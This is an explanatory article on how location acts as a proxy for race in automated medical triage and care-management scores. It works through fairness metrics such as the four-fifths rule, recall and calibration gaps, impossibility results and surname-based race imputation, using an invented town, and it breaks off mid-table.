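# Location as a stand-in for race in automated triage, and what fixed fairness limits detect

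## How triage tools rank patients and how location enters the ranking

Automated triage software ranks or sorts patients by urgency or need. Hospitals and insurers use it when they cannot give everyone the same attention at once. In emergency departments, it helps staff decide who sees a doctor first. In programmes for people with chronic illness, it helps select the small share who are offered extra nursing support. The software produces a number or a level for each patient, and a nurse, doctor or administrator usually makes the final decision.

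Many triage tools leave out race, which is a protected characteristic, meaning the law restricts unequal treatment based on it. A tool that omits race may still rank equally ill Black and white patients differently, because other information in a medical record can provide much of the same information. In the United States, a patient's address is a prime example.

### Emergency severity levels

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. A nurse assigns the level by working through four questions in order. A patient who needs a lifesaving intervention at once is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused or in severe pain is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resources the visit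 will take, such as blood tests, imaging or intravenous drugs. Several kinds mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs, and an abnormal pulse, breathing rate or oxygen reading can move the patient to a more urgent level.

This process doesn't use the patient's address, but it does depend on judgement. In studies that the handbook cites, nurses assigned the right level 59% of the time, and in the Veterans Administration system they gave Black patients less urgent levels than white patients. So triage was not neutral even before AI tools began to supplement it.

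*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three emergency departments in one health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. Its inputs, called features, are data that staff collect when a patient arrives: age, sex, mode of arrival, five vital signs, the main complaint and active medical problems. Its model predicts three outcomes: critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next, and admission to hospital. A recorded outcome that developers train a tool to predict is called a label.

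For each new patient, the model calculates a probability of each outcome and uses cut-offs to convert the probabilities into a level. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, the model recommends level 1 or 2. It sorts the remaining patients into levels 3 to 5 by their probability of admission. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation, and the nurse can overrule it.

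Patients at levels 1 and 2 go first. Those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area and leave quickly, while those at level 3 tend to wait longer. After the tool was introduced, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Several of the authors work for Danaher Diagnostics, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the whole change. But if a tool can cause shifts of this size, errors that fall mainly on one group will affect many patients.

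### Care-management risk scores

Care-management programmes work over longer periods, giving patients with complex needs extra nursing and coordination. Because places are limited, health systems usually offer them by risk score. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues analysed one of the most widely used scores in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They cite industry estimates that tools of this class rank roughly 200 million Americans each year.

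The score uses features from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer excluded race. The label is the patient's total medical spending in the following year, so patients get high scores if their claims resemble those of people who later had high spending, whatever the reason for that spending. In the health system the researchers studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For patients above the 55th percentile, the health system sent the primary care doctor background data and asked whether the patient would benefit. Such programmes provide dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments.

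A health system wants to know who will gain most from the programme. Because that is hard to estimate, it assumes that the people with the greatest needs will gain most, and it uses spending as a measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that spending is appealing because it combines many health needs into one figure and is already available in usable form in many datasets. Using spending to measure need was also the source of the racial bias that the 2019 audit found.

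Other scores use different labels. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) evaluated a score at UC Davis Health in California that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital stay or an emergency visit in the next 12 months. Its developers started with 215 features and kept 31. They set the cut-off at 60 based on how many patients the outreach staff could handle, so it doesn't mark a medical boundary and could be lower with more staff. Staff review the patients above the cut-off with the primary care clinician, contact those who seem suitable, assess their needs and begin a care plan.

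### Why an address carries information about race

American neighbourhoods differ in race partly because governments and businesses set out to separate people. Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, list zoning laws, discrimination in mortgage lending, prejudice among estate agents and the ghettoization of public housing as the means. In redlining, a form of lending discrimination, lenders and federal agencies marked whole neighbourhoods, typically Black ones, as bad risks, and residents struggled to get an ordinary mortgage even if their own finances were sound. Congress outlawed the practice in 1968, but the ban did not move anyone or give families the housing wealth they had been unable to build. Rajkomar and colleagues link the resulting concentration of Black city-dwellers in inferior housing to poor health.

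In a segregated city, a patient's address can help predict the patient's race. Suppose that 20% of a hospital's patients are Black, but that in one ZIP code (a US postal district) the share is 80%. Someone who knows nothing about a patient would estimate a 20% chance that the patient is Black. Learning that the patient comes from that ZIP code would raise the estimate to 80%. In a city without segregation, the estimate would stay at 20%.

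If a tool lowers the score of everyone from that ZIP code, four in five of the patients it disadvantages are Black, even if the tool never infers anyone's race. ZIP code is then a proxy feature, meaning that it carries information about a protected characteristic and affects the output in place of that characteristic.

But an address can also carry information about illness. Gupta and colleagues grouped 114,311 patients by the Healthy Places Index, a California measure of community conditions. Within a year, 6.9% of patients in the least healthy quarter of areas had an unplanned hospital stay, compared with 3.0% in the healthiest quarter. A developer who ignores location may therefore discard a real sign of need.

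### How location enters

Sometimes a tool's list of features explicitly includes location, as an address, a ZIP code or a deprivation index. Researchers build deprivation indices from census data on income, education, work and housing to score small areas. The best-known US example is the Area Deprivation Index (ADI). The UC Davis team considered both the ADI and the Healthy Places Index when it chose its features. An auditor can find these inputs by reading the documentation, but the inputs will not cover every patient. The team had no ADI value for 5.6% of patients and no Healthy Places value for 7.4%, because the health system had no address on file for them.

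Other features track place without naming it, such as distance to the hospital and type of insurance, which varies with local jobs and incomes. Past visits are another common one, and the review *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine* (2026) includes prior use of care among the data that emergency departments can supply to AI. Visits depend on more than illness. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that distance, transport, work and child care keep poorer people from seeing a doctor even when they are insured. In their sample, Black patients averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and white patients 4.94, but Black patients averaged 0.35 emergency visits and white patients 0.19. The effect on the ranking therefore depends on which visits a tool treats as a sign of illness. Counting outpatient visits would tend to move Black patients down,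 and counting emergency visits would tend to move them up.

Location can also enter the ranking less obviously, through mode of arrival, which is an input to the tool that Levin and colleagues describe. Under the heading of geography, the Emergency Nurses Association cautions nurses that a level 1 patient may come in by the front door rather than by ambulance, and that the manner of arrival should not keep them from assigning the right level. Ambulance arrival is probably a fair sign of severity on average, and the model also uses vital signs, so the feature may do no harm. But in a district where ambulances are slow or residents fear the bill, more very ill patients will come by car, and the feature could count against them.

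A triage tool could still infer race even if every location input were removed. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs* that machine-learning models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, which no emergency tool can do without. Rajkomar and colleagues do not recommend simply withholding group membership from a model, partly because complex models can infer it from other data and partly because removing features can make predictions worse for all patients.

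Location can also enter through the records a model learns from, before anyone picks a feature. In UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*, Marshall Chin, a physician and co-author of the 2018 article, explains that poorer patients in Chicago may go to his hospital for one admission and to the county hospital for the next. Richer patients tend to stay with one hospital, so his hospital has fuller records on them and will probably predict their outcomes better. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Juhn and colleagues in children with asthma. Relevant records were missing for 41% of children from poorer families and 24% of those from better-off ones. The prediction models' balanced error rate, which averages the rates of missed cases and false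 alarms, was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter.

Thin records add bias as well as noise, because a person who rarely sees a doctor has a short list of diagnoses, which looks like good health. Hospital staff can record social difficulties such as unstable housing with billing entries called Z codes, but Penn LDI's *Reaching Across the Aisle to Lower Health Care Costs* reports that patients with more contact with the health system had more of them. Staff entered the codes for 2.8% of patients with simpler conditions and only 1.5% of the most complex, although people with several chronic illnesses tend to face greater social risks. Gaps in care can also distort the label, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict. If residents of a district get less care than they need, their recorded spending understates their illness, and a model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce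 the shortfall. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, describe this mismeasurement of the target as label bias.

### The Chicago length-of-stay model

A case from the University of Chicago's hospital system shows how explicitly using location can go wrong even when the prediction is good. The work began at the end of 2017, according to an account on The Living Library, and Rajkomar and colleagues published the example in December 2018.

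The hospital wanted patients to go home as soon as they were ready. Its data scientists trained a model on three years of records to predict which patients were likely to leave early, so that case managers, who were in short supply, could remove anything that might delay them. The model first used only clinical data. When the data scientists added other information about the patients, they found that ZIP code was one of the best predictors of length of stay. Chin confirms that adding it made the model more accurate.

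Patients from poor or predominantly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer. Since the plan was to send case managers to the patients with the shortest predicted stays, using ZIP codes would have moved them down the list. The extra help would have gone to a group that was mostly white, better educated and better off. The data scientists noticed this themselves, and Chin says it horrified them. They took the problem to the hospital's diversity and equity committee, and together they designed a checklist for building and deploying later models.

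People from those ZIP codes did stay longer, and a test of accuracy would have favoured keeping the feature. The harm came from combining the ZIP code with a rule that prioritised patients with short predicted stays. If the hospital had sent its case managers to the patients with the longest predicted stays, the same feature would have directed help towards the poorer neighbourhoods. An auditor who checked only the list of inputs could not have distinguished the two versions, because both used the ZIP code.

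Comparing results between groups looks more promising, and many audits do it with a fixed fairness limit, a numerical bound on the difference between groups that is set in advance and applied alike to every tool and setting. One example is the four-fifths rule, which compares the shares of each group that a process selects. A large enough gap in Chicago would have broken this rule, though neither Rajkomar and colleagues nor Chin reported the gap's size. The UC Davis score is harder to judge. Gupta and colleagues found that, at the same predicted risk, people in the least healthy areas later used more hospital care than people in the healthiest, which suggests that the score understated their needs. Yet the cut-off identified 46% of the patients from the least healthy areas who later had an unplanned hospital stay, and only 27% of such patients from the healthiest. Because the score disadvantages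 people in the least healthy areas on one measure and serves them better on the other, it is unclear whether a number fixed in advance can detect when location is working against a racial group.

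## Calculating a fixed fairness limit and seeing what it misses

Auditors in a real hospital rarely know who truly needed help, so this example uses an invented town where everyone's need is known and we can check what a fairness limit detects. The town has 10,000 patients, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B, and two districts, North and South. Most of group A lives in North, and three-quarters of group B lives in South. A care-management programme uses a tool to choose its patients. In both districts, 10% of group A and 16% of group B need the programme.

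The tool selects everyone in need in North but only half of those in need in South. It never selects anyone who doesn't need the programme, and within each district it selects the same share of people in need from each group.

| | North | South | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: patients | 7,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Group A: in need | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Group A: selected | 700 | 50 | 750 |
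| Group B: patients | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Group B: in need | 80 | 240 | 320 |
| Group B: selected | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The tool misses 170 people in need, all of them in South. Group B makes up a fifth of the town but accounts for 120 of the 170.

### The selection-rate ratio

The best-known fixed limit, the four-fifths rule, uses only the number of people selected:

selection rate = patients selected in a group ÷ all patients in the group

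selection-rate ratio = lowest group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

The rule flags any process with a ratio below 0.8. In the town, the tool selects 750 of 8,000 patients in group A (9.4%) and 200 of 2,000 in group B (10%). The ratio of these rates is 0.94, so the tool passes. Group B has the higher rate, so someone who saw only these figures might think group A had more reason to complain.

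The rule comes from guidelines on the tests and procedures employers use to choose staff, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in August 1978. Under the guidelines, federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). The same paragraph says that a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and that a larger one may not if the numbers are small or special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual.

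An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can still defend it by validating it, for example by showing that test scores predict important parts of job performance. So 0.8 was originally the ratio below which an employer had to justify its procedure. An audit that uses 0.8 as a pass-or-fail limit leaves out that justification.

Under the guidelines' "bottom line" provision, the agencies usually don't examine the separate parts of a selection process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. An auditor who applied the same practice to the town would stop at 0.94 and not examine South.

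### Recall and calibration gaps

Recall takes need into account:

recall = selected patients in need ÷ all patients in need

recall gap = highest group's recall − lowest group's recall

Recall has no limit as familiar as four-fifths is for selection rates, so suppose the auditor allows a gap of 10 percentage points. Recall is 750 out of 800 in group A (93.75%) and 200 out of 320 in group B (62.5%). The gap is 31.25 points, so the tool fails.

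The whole gap comes from where people live. For both groups, recall is 100% in North and 50% in South. Group B has lower recall overall because 75% of its members in need live in South, compared with 12.5% of group A's. An auditor who compared the groups only within each district would therefore report no gap.

Calibration works in the other direction, starting from the score and asking how many people with that score turn out to be in need:

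calibration gap = difference between the groups in the share of patients in need, among patients with the same score

The town's tool gives only two scores, selected and not selected. Precision, the share of selected patients who are in need, is 100% in both groups. Among patients not selected, 50 of 7,250 in group A are in need (0.7%), compared with 120 of 1,800 in group B (6.7%). A patient who is not selected is therefore almost ten times as likely to need the programme in group B as in group A. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of gap, but less extreme, between the least and most healthy areas in the UC Davis data.

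The difference between 0.7% and 6.7% is only 6 percentage points, so it would pass a 10-point limit on the calibration gap. When few people are in need, a limit set in percentage points can allow large relative differences.

### When the label has the same gap as the tool

So far the auditor has known who is in need. In practice, the auditor would have to use a label, such as recorded illness or recorded use of care. Suppose the town's label counts people as in need only if they received care, and half of those in need in South never reached a doctor. A tool trained on these records learns to find people who received care. By this label, 750 people in group A and 200 in group B are in need, and the tool selects exactly these people.

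Measured recall is now 100% in both groups. The calibration gap is zero, because nobody outside the programme has a recorded need. The selection rates also look ideal, since recorded need is 9.4% in group A and 10% in group B. All three measures rely on records that omit the same 170 people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Tightening the recall limit from 10 points to 1 would not change the result. The spending label that Obermeyer and colleagues examined had a related fault.

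Real data can also suggest bias in the wrong direction. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested several scores that predict unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge, using 10.6 million discharges from Maryland and Florida. In Florida, a common score called the LACE index missed 71% of readmissions among white patients and 60% among Black patients. Among discharges that did not lead to a readmission, it wrongly marked 12% as high-risk for white patients and 18% for Black patients.

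Taken at face value, these figures mean that the index overlooks white patients and wastes help on Black ones. The researchers doubted that reading because Black patients had more chronic illness and longer stays on average. Earlier research also suggested that Black and poorer patients more often delay or skip care, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been people who needed to go back to hospital and didn't. If so, a manager who cut the "wasted" help would be taking it from sicker patients. Discharge records can't prove this explanation because they don't show who should have returned, but it is plausible enough that the error rates alone can't show which group the index disadvantages.

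A small gap can also be misleading, because both groups may be doing badly. Wang and colleagues found that the differences between Black and white patients shrank in hospitals with a larger share of Black patients. In Maryland, the hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black were in neighbourhoods with few resources, and patients of both races had similar, above-average readmission rates. Similarly, South in the invented town has no gap between the groups, but half the people in need there go without help.

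### Why a better tool can fail the four-fifths rule

Suppose the town discards the tool and shares the same 950 places by need alone. If the 1,120 people in need have equal needs, a lottery would give each of them an 85% chance of a place. On average, group A would get 679 places and group B 271. Recall would be 85% in both groups, but the selection rates would be 8.5% for group A and 13.6% for group B, a ratio of 0.625, so the town would fail the four-fifths rule.

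To see why, count the patients who are both selected and in need, as a share of their group. There are two ways to get this figure: multiply the selection rate by precision, or multiply the rate of need by recall. The two must be equal, so:

selection rate = rate of need × recall ÷ precision

If a tool makes no false selections, its precision is 1, so the selection-rate ratio is the ratio of need multiplied by the ratio of recall. Sharing by need makes recall equal, so the selection-rate ratio equals the ratio of need, 10% ÷ 16% = 0.625. For the original tool, the ratio is 0.625 × (93.75% ÷ 62.5%) = 0.94. The original tool passes because its lower recall in group B roughly cancels out that group's greater need.

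The same thing happens if the town adds places and improves the tool until it finds everyone in South:

| Share of need found in South | Places used | Selection-rate ratio | Four-fifths rule | Recall gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 780 | 0.46 | fail | 62.5 |
| 25% | 865 | 0.77 | fail | 46.9 |
| 50% | 950 | 0.94 | pass | 31.3 |
| 75% | 1,035 | 0.75 | fail | 15.6 |
| 100% | 1,120 | 0.63 | fail | 0 |

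The tool passes only if it identifies between about 27% and 66% of the people in need in South. It would reach a perfect ratio of 1.00 while missing 56% of them. A developer who tracked only this ratio would have a reason to stop improving the tool at that point.

If the town keeps the number of places at 950 and gives them all to people in need, the rule allows group B between 159 and 226 of them. Group B's share by need is 271, which is above that range. To satisfy the rule and keep recall equal, the town would have to give about 159 places to people in group A who don't need them, and recall would fall from 85% to 71% in both groups.

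These numbers depend on the difference in need. If need were 10% in both groups, the original tool's ratio would be 0.67, and the four-fifths rule would correctly flag it. The rule works well when a fair process would select the groups at similar rates. That may be a reasonable starting assumption for many jobs, but rates of illness often differ between groups. In the Florida data, the LACE index marked as high-risk 14.8% of white patients' discharges and 21.3% of Black patients', a ratio of 0.69. Under the rule, that would count as adverse impact on white patients, although their recorded readmission rate was also lower (13.9% against 17.1%).

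Coots and colleagues use lung cancer screening to show how equalising the rates could affect patients. Scans can find tumours early, but they also lead to false alarms and invasive biopsies, so doctors recommend them only to people at high risk. The recommended cut-off is an estimated risk of 2%, which Coots and colleagues treat as the point where the expected benefits equal the harms. In data from a large US trial, 74% of Black participants, 62% of white, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants were above the cut-off, so the lowest rate was less than half the highest.

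To bring every group to 62%, doctors would need a cut-off of about 2.6% for Black patients and 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic patients. Black patients with a risk between 2% and 2.6% would lose a scan likely to help them. Asian and Hispanic patients with a risk between 1.2% and 2% would get scans likely to do more harm than good.

A limit on recall causes a similar problem. Among patients with lung cancer, the risk score with a 2% cut-off misses 10% of Black patients, 13% of white patients, 28% of Asian patients and 44% of Hispanic patients. Bringing all four miss rates to about 15% would require cut-offs ranging from 1.1% for Hispanic patients to 2.3% for Black patients, and some low-risk people would again get scans they would be better off without.

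This argument assumes that the estimated risks are accurate in every group. In the invented town they aren't, because the tool gives a low score to half the people in need in South. The recall gap there is a fault, and selecting more people in South would reduce it. In lung screening, most of the gap could come from real differences in risk. An auditor can't tell from the size of a recall gap which explanation is right.

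### Limits that cannot all be met at once

Besides equal recall, an auditor might want equal precision, meaning that selected patients are equally likely to be in need whichever group they belong to. The auditor might also want equal false positive rates, meaning that the tool wrongly selects the same share of the people not in need in each group. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a tool generally cannot satisfy all three when the groups differ in their rate of need.

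Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants and found both patterns.

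The proof needs only some counting. Take a group of N patients in which a share p is in need:

- The tool correctly selects p × N × recall patients.
- It wrongly selects (1 − p) × N × false positive rate patients.
- By the definition of precision, the number of wrong selections divided by the number of correct ones is (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

Putting these together and cancelling N gives Chouldechova's equation:

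false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

Suppose that the town buys a cruder tool and offers 1,400 places. The tool selects 1,000 people in group A, of whom 600 are in need, and 400 in group B, of whom 240 are in need. Precision is 60% in both groups, and recall is 75% in both. But the tool wrongly selects 400 of the 7,200 people in group A who are not in need (5.6%) and 160 of the 1,680 in group B (9.5%). The equation gives the same results:

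- Group A: (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × 0.75 = 0.056
- Group B: (0.16 ÷ 0.84) × (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × 0.75 = 0.095

Only the first term differs between the groups, and it depends on need alone. To lower group B's false positive rate to 5.6% while keeping recall at 75%, the tool could make only 93 wrong selections in that group. Precision would then be 72% in group B and still 60% in group A, so equalizing the false positive rates would make precision unequal. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and recall, those rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

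The conflict disappears if a tool makes no wrong selections. Precision is then 100%, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and recall can take any value. The original tool in the town makes no wrong selections, so its vendor could not use Chouldechova's result to excuse the 31-point recall gap.

The equation also doesn't determine which measure to give up. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and her analysis of harm covers only cases in which a high score brings a penalty, so a false positive may lead to a longer prison sentence. In care management, a false positive wastes a place by giving someone nursing support they don't need, while someone the tool misses gets no support. That is a good reason to prioritize recall in triage, though wasted places matter more as places become scarcer.

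Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, people in need have the same average score in both groups, and so do people not in need. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of need.

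A little algebra shows why. Let y be the average score of people in need and x the average score of everyone else. If a group's scores are calibrated, its overall average equals its rate of need:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to

x = p × (1 − y + x)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both only if the bracket is zero. Then x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. If prediction is less than perfect, x or y must differ between the groups. For example, if people in need average 50% in both of the town's groups, those not in need must average 5.6% in group A and 9.5% in group B.

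Most fixed limits allow some slack, and Kleinberg and colleagues extended the proof to conditions that hold only approximately. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the data must come closer to perfect prediction or equal need. Some combinations of limits can still be met. In the example, the averages for people not in need differ by 4 points, so a 5-point limit could be met but a 2-point limit could not, unless another condition were relaxed. Whoever sets the limits therefore has to know the rates of need first. The result applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with nurses' judgement would not avoid it.

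### The case for fixed limits

Despite these problems, a fixed limit may be better than what many developers do now. Rountree and Lin, in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025), reviewed 45 influential papers on predicting heart disease and severe COVID-19, and none evaluated a fairness measure. A shortage of data on minority groups explains some of this, but several of the studies had enough data for at least one comparison, such as between men and women. Rountree and Lin accept that no measure suits every case and that many conflict, but they want developers to use fairness measures routinely.

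One reason to calculate a fixed fairness limit is that it takes little work. The four-fifths rule requires only a list of patients showing each person's group and whether the tool selected them, so an auditor can apply it in the first month, long before anyone knows which patients became seriously ill. Recall and calibration also require outcomes, but once those are available, the calculation takes minutes.

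Using the same measures everywhere also makes tools comparable. Wang and colleagues tested a federal readmission model in Maryland with its published settings, then retrained it on local data. The difference in false positive rates between Black and white patients fell from 11 points to 4, and the model's predictions became more accurate. This comparison would help a health system choose between the two versions, even without knowing what caused the remaining 4 points. Wang and colleagues recommend such measures as a quick, routine check for where to investigate, but warn against using them alone to decide who gets help.

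A limit set in advance is also harder to dismiss. In the COMPAS dispute, the critics and the vendor, Northpointe, each relied on a measure that supported their case. If the courts had specified the measure and the limit before buying the score, Northpointe could still have objected to the choice, but only before seeing the results.

Fixed limits do catch large failures. If the town's tool ignored South, it would select 8.75% of group A and 4% of group B. The ratio of these rates, 0.46, would fail the four-fifths rule, which requires no data on need. A hospital that used no limit might not notice the disparity for years.

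### The quota objection

Critics of numerical limits argue that they encourage decisions based on race. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel made this case against the 1978 hiring guidelines in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. The opinion concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal outcomes without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to adjust outcomes by race.

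One of its examples is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others and it feared a lawsuit. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

The guidelines' status is now uncertain. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has removed references to them from its own hiring rules. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. But the DOJ opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Health care has its own rules.

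The invented town shows that the quota objection has some force regardless of the law. If a manager had shared out the 950 places by need and then had to satisfy the four-fifths rule, they could do so by moving 45 places from group B to group A. The manager would be choosing patients by race, and the group with the greater need would lose places. This would be less tempting if a ratio below 0.8 only started an inquiry, because the manager could explain that the groups' needs differ. The Office of Legal Counsel would probably reply that the threat of an inquiry is pressure enough. That is a fair concern where inquiries are expensive, but it applies less to a hospital's internal audit, which can settle the matter by checking rates of need.

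### Separating a bad measure from a bad limit

A better choice of measure would remove some of the failures in the town. The original tool passes the four-fifths rule because selection rates leave out need. A 10-point limit on recall, calculated from true need, is just as fixed, but it gives the right result in both cases, since the tool fails it and sharing by need passes.

Other failures come from the data. When the label omits people in South who received no care, every measure based on it is inaccurate. A flexible limit that an expert committee adjusted for each tool would fail for the same reason, so the remedy is a better label.

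Making one group worse off can also satisfy a limit on the difference between groups, whether or not the number is fixed. The town could meet its recall limit by cutting group A's places from 750 to 500, which would make recall 62.5% in both groups. But 250 places would go unused, and nobody in group B would be better off. A minimum level of recall for every group would rule this out.

Applying one limit everywhere is still a problem because need and stakes vary. A fair process would produce a selection-rate ratio of 0.625 in the town, but the same ratio would be a sign of serious trouble in a town where both groups have equal need. An auditor could compare the ratio with the one expected from local need, but the limit would then no longer be fixed. A 10-point recall gap is also far worse in a tool that identifies patients who need resuscitation than in one that sends reminders about check-ups.

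A fixed limit also divides results into pass and fail, even though the harm changes gradually. With 950 places going to people in need, the town passes the four-fifths rule if group B gets 159 of them and fails if it gets 158. In a small hospital, chance alone could change a pass to a fail, or a fail to a pass.

A town-wide limit also cannot identify the cause of a gap. A second tool that does not use location could find 93.75% of the need in group A and 62.5% in group B, in both North and South. It would select 750 people from group A and 200 from group B, as the original tool does, and would have the same selection-rate ratio, recall gap and calibration gap. The original tool fails people because of their district, while the second fails them because of their group, and the auditor can distinguish the two only by breaking the results down by district.

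## Getting reliable group data for the audit

To compare groups, an auditor needs to know each patient's race, but health organisations often have no record of it. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* reports that race is missing for roughly one in five people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and that the share varies widely between states. Private insurers may have even less of this data. According to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care*, a large Massachusetts health plan had self-reported race for only 19% of the members studied, so the researchers had to estimate it for the other 81%.

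### Dropping patients whose race is missing

The easiest response is to leave out patients whose race is not recorded, but that is safe only if they resemble the patients who remain. Suppose staff in the invented town record the race of everyone who joins the care-management programme, because a nurse interviews them, but clinics in South never asked 40% of the other patients. The auditor would then have 1,448 patients on record in group B, 200 of them selected (13.8%), and 7,620 in group A, 750 of them selected (9.8%). The selection-rate ratio would be 0.71, compared with 0.94 with complete records, and group A would appear to be at a disadvantage. The recall gap would also shrink from 31 points to 23, because many of the people the tool missed in South would be missing from the audit.

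The best way to fill in missing race and ethnicity data is to ask the patients, though this takes time and some will decline. Other information in their records can fill some of the gaps. *Decreasing missingness in race and ethnicity data by inclusion of preferred language* compared patients' preferred language with the race or ethnicity they had reported. Of those who preferred Spanish, 99% had reported being Hispanic or Latino, so a hospital could fill in that category with little risk. But only 14% of Uzbek speakers had reported being Asian, the category the researchers had planned to assign them, and Uzbek was left out. Language also can't distinguish between Black and white patients who prefer English.

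Recorded race can be wrong too. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which existing datasets misclassified more than 80% of people who identified themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native. An auditor using such data might wrongly conclude that the group was too small to check, because most of its members were recorded in another category.

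### Estimating race from a surname and an address

When asking isn't practical, US auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It produces imputed race, which is a probability of belonging to each racial group. The surname gives a starting probability, because the Census Bureau publishes the racial breakdown of people with each common surname. The address then raises or lowers it by Bayes' rule, which Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, write in this form:

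P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

P(area | group) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. It is easy to confuse with the share of the area's residents who belong to the group.

Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname are in group B, and that a patient with this surname lives in South. South is home to 75% of group B and 12.5% of group A, so the calculation is:

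- Group B: 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225
- Group A: 0.70 × 0.125 = 0.0875
- Probability of group B: 0.225 ÷ (0.225 + 0.0875) = 72%

If the same patient lived in North, the probability would be 11%.

Multiplying the two pieces of information is valid only if surname and address are independent within each group. Members of group B with this surname must be as likely to live in South as other members of group B. Xin and Hooker's paper notes that this may not hold, because people often live near relatives who share their name. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) describes another problem: when a woman takes her husband's surname, the name reflects his race and not hers. The resulting bias is the product of three quantities: how common such surnames are, how much they lower the chance that BISG assigns these women to their own race, and how far the women's outcomes differ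 from those of other women of their race. If a triage tool selected these women at the same rate as other women of their race, the misassignment would not bias that group's estimate.

Some surnames aren't in the census table. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) estimates that the table covers about 90% of voters. For the rest, standard BISG uses a generic starting probability, so the estimate depends mostly on the address. A variant called BIFSG adds first names.

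BISG is accurate by the usual measures. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* gives concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four groups on which it is most reliable. A concordance of 0.93 for Black borrowers means that if you pick one Black borrower and one other borrower at random, BISG gives the Black borrower the higher probability of being Black 93% of the time. Accuracy can be lower for small or mixed groups. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* used individual and neighbourhood data to predict the race of children at two Atlanta hospitals. Its best methods were right for 84% of the children held back for testing, but were least accurate for Hispanic ethnicity and the category "Other".

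A high concordance doesn't guarantee a good audit, because concordance measures how well BISG ranks people by their probability of belonging to a group, while an auditor needs the group's average outcome.

### Imputing race from place in the invented town

Suppose the town's auditor has no recorded race and no useful surnames, and knows only that 60% of South's patients and 6.7% of North's are in group B. The auditor could give each patient the most likely label, which would count all of South as group B and all of North as group A. Or the auditor could weight by probability, counting each patient in South as 0.6 of a person in group B and 0.4 of a person in group A.

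| How the auditor assigns race | Group A selected | Group B selected | Selection-rate ratio | Recall gap (points) |
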